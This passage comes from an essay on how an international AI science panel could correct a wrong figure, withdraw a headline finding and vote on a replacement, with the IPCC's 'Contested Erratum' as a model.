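The editor should correct the figure at once and mark the headline as no longer supported, without writing a new one. The chapter's authors would then propose a replacement, and the panel would have 30 days to vote. The panel may well need that time, because the corrected figure alone does not justify the opposite headline. Other studies might show that safeguards improved, or the attackers in December might have been more skilled.

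The rules also have to cover a failed vote. Under a two-thirds rule, any 14 members could block a replacement. If the old headline then came back, members who liked it would have a reason to block every alternative. The old headline should therefore stay withdrawn, with the corrected figures and the competing views in its place. The IPCC has a similar last resort. When its officers and authors cannot agree on a correction, its chair signs a "Contested Erratum", which describes the claimed error and explains that the issue must wait for a later assessment.

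Even the power to withdraw a headline can be abused. A company that noticed the error in March could keep quiet until the week before a summit in May, and delegates would arrive to find the main conclusion missing. They would still be better off than if they had relied on a false conclusion. The second checker should have no ties to the companies concerned. The notice should give the corrected figures and the date of the vote, so that delegates have something accurate to discuss.

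Under these rules, premise 4 holds for most updates, at least for the scientists' agreement, because the panel would have agreed in advance who could make which changes. A new headline would not have the panel's agreement until the panel voted on it. Governments that had formally approved a text would also need to approve the new headline or delegate that power, as the IPCC can for errors. Neither AI body has tried changing a text this often, so whether outsiders would trust it is unknown.

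Governments' trust would depend partly on how they learned of a reversal. An official who downloaded the report in Spanish in February will not see a notice on the English web page in April. When the panel withdraws a headline, it should tell every government directly, in all six languages, on the same day.
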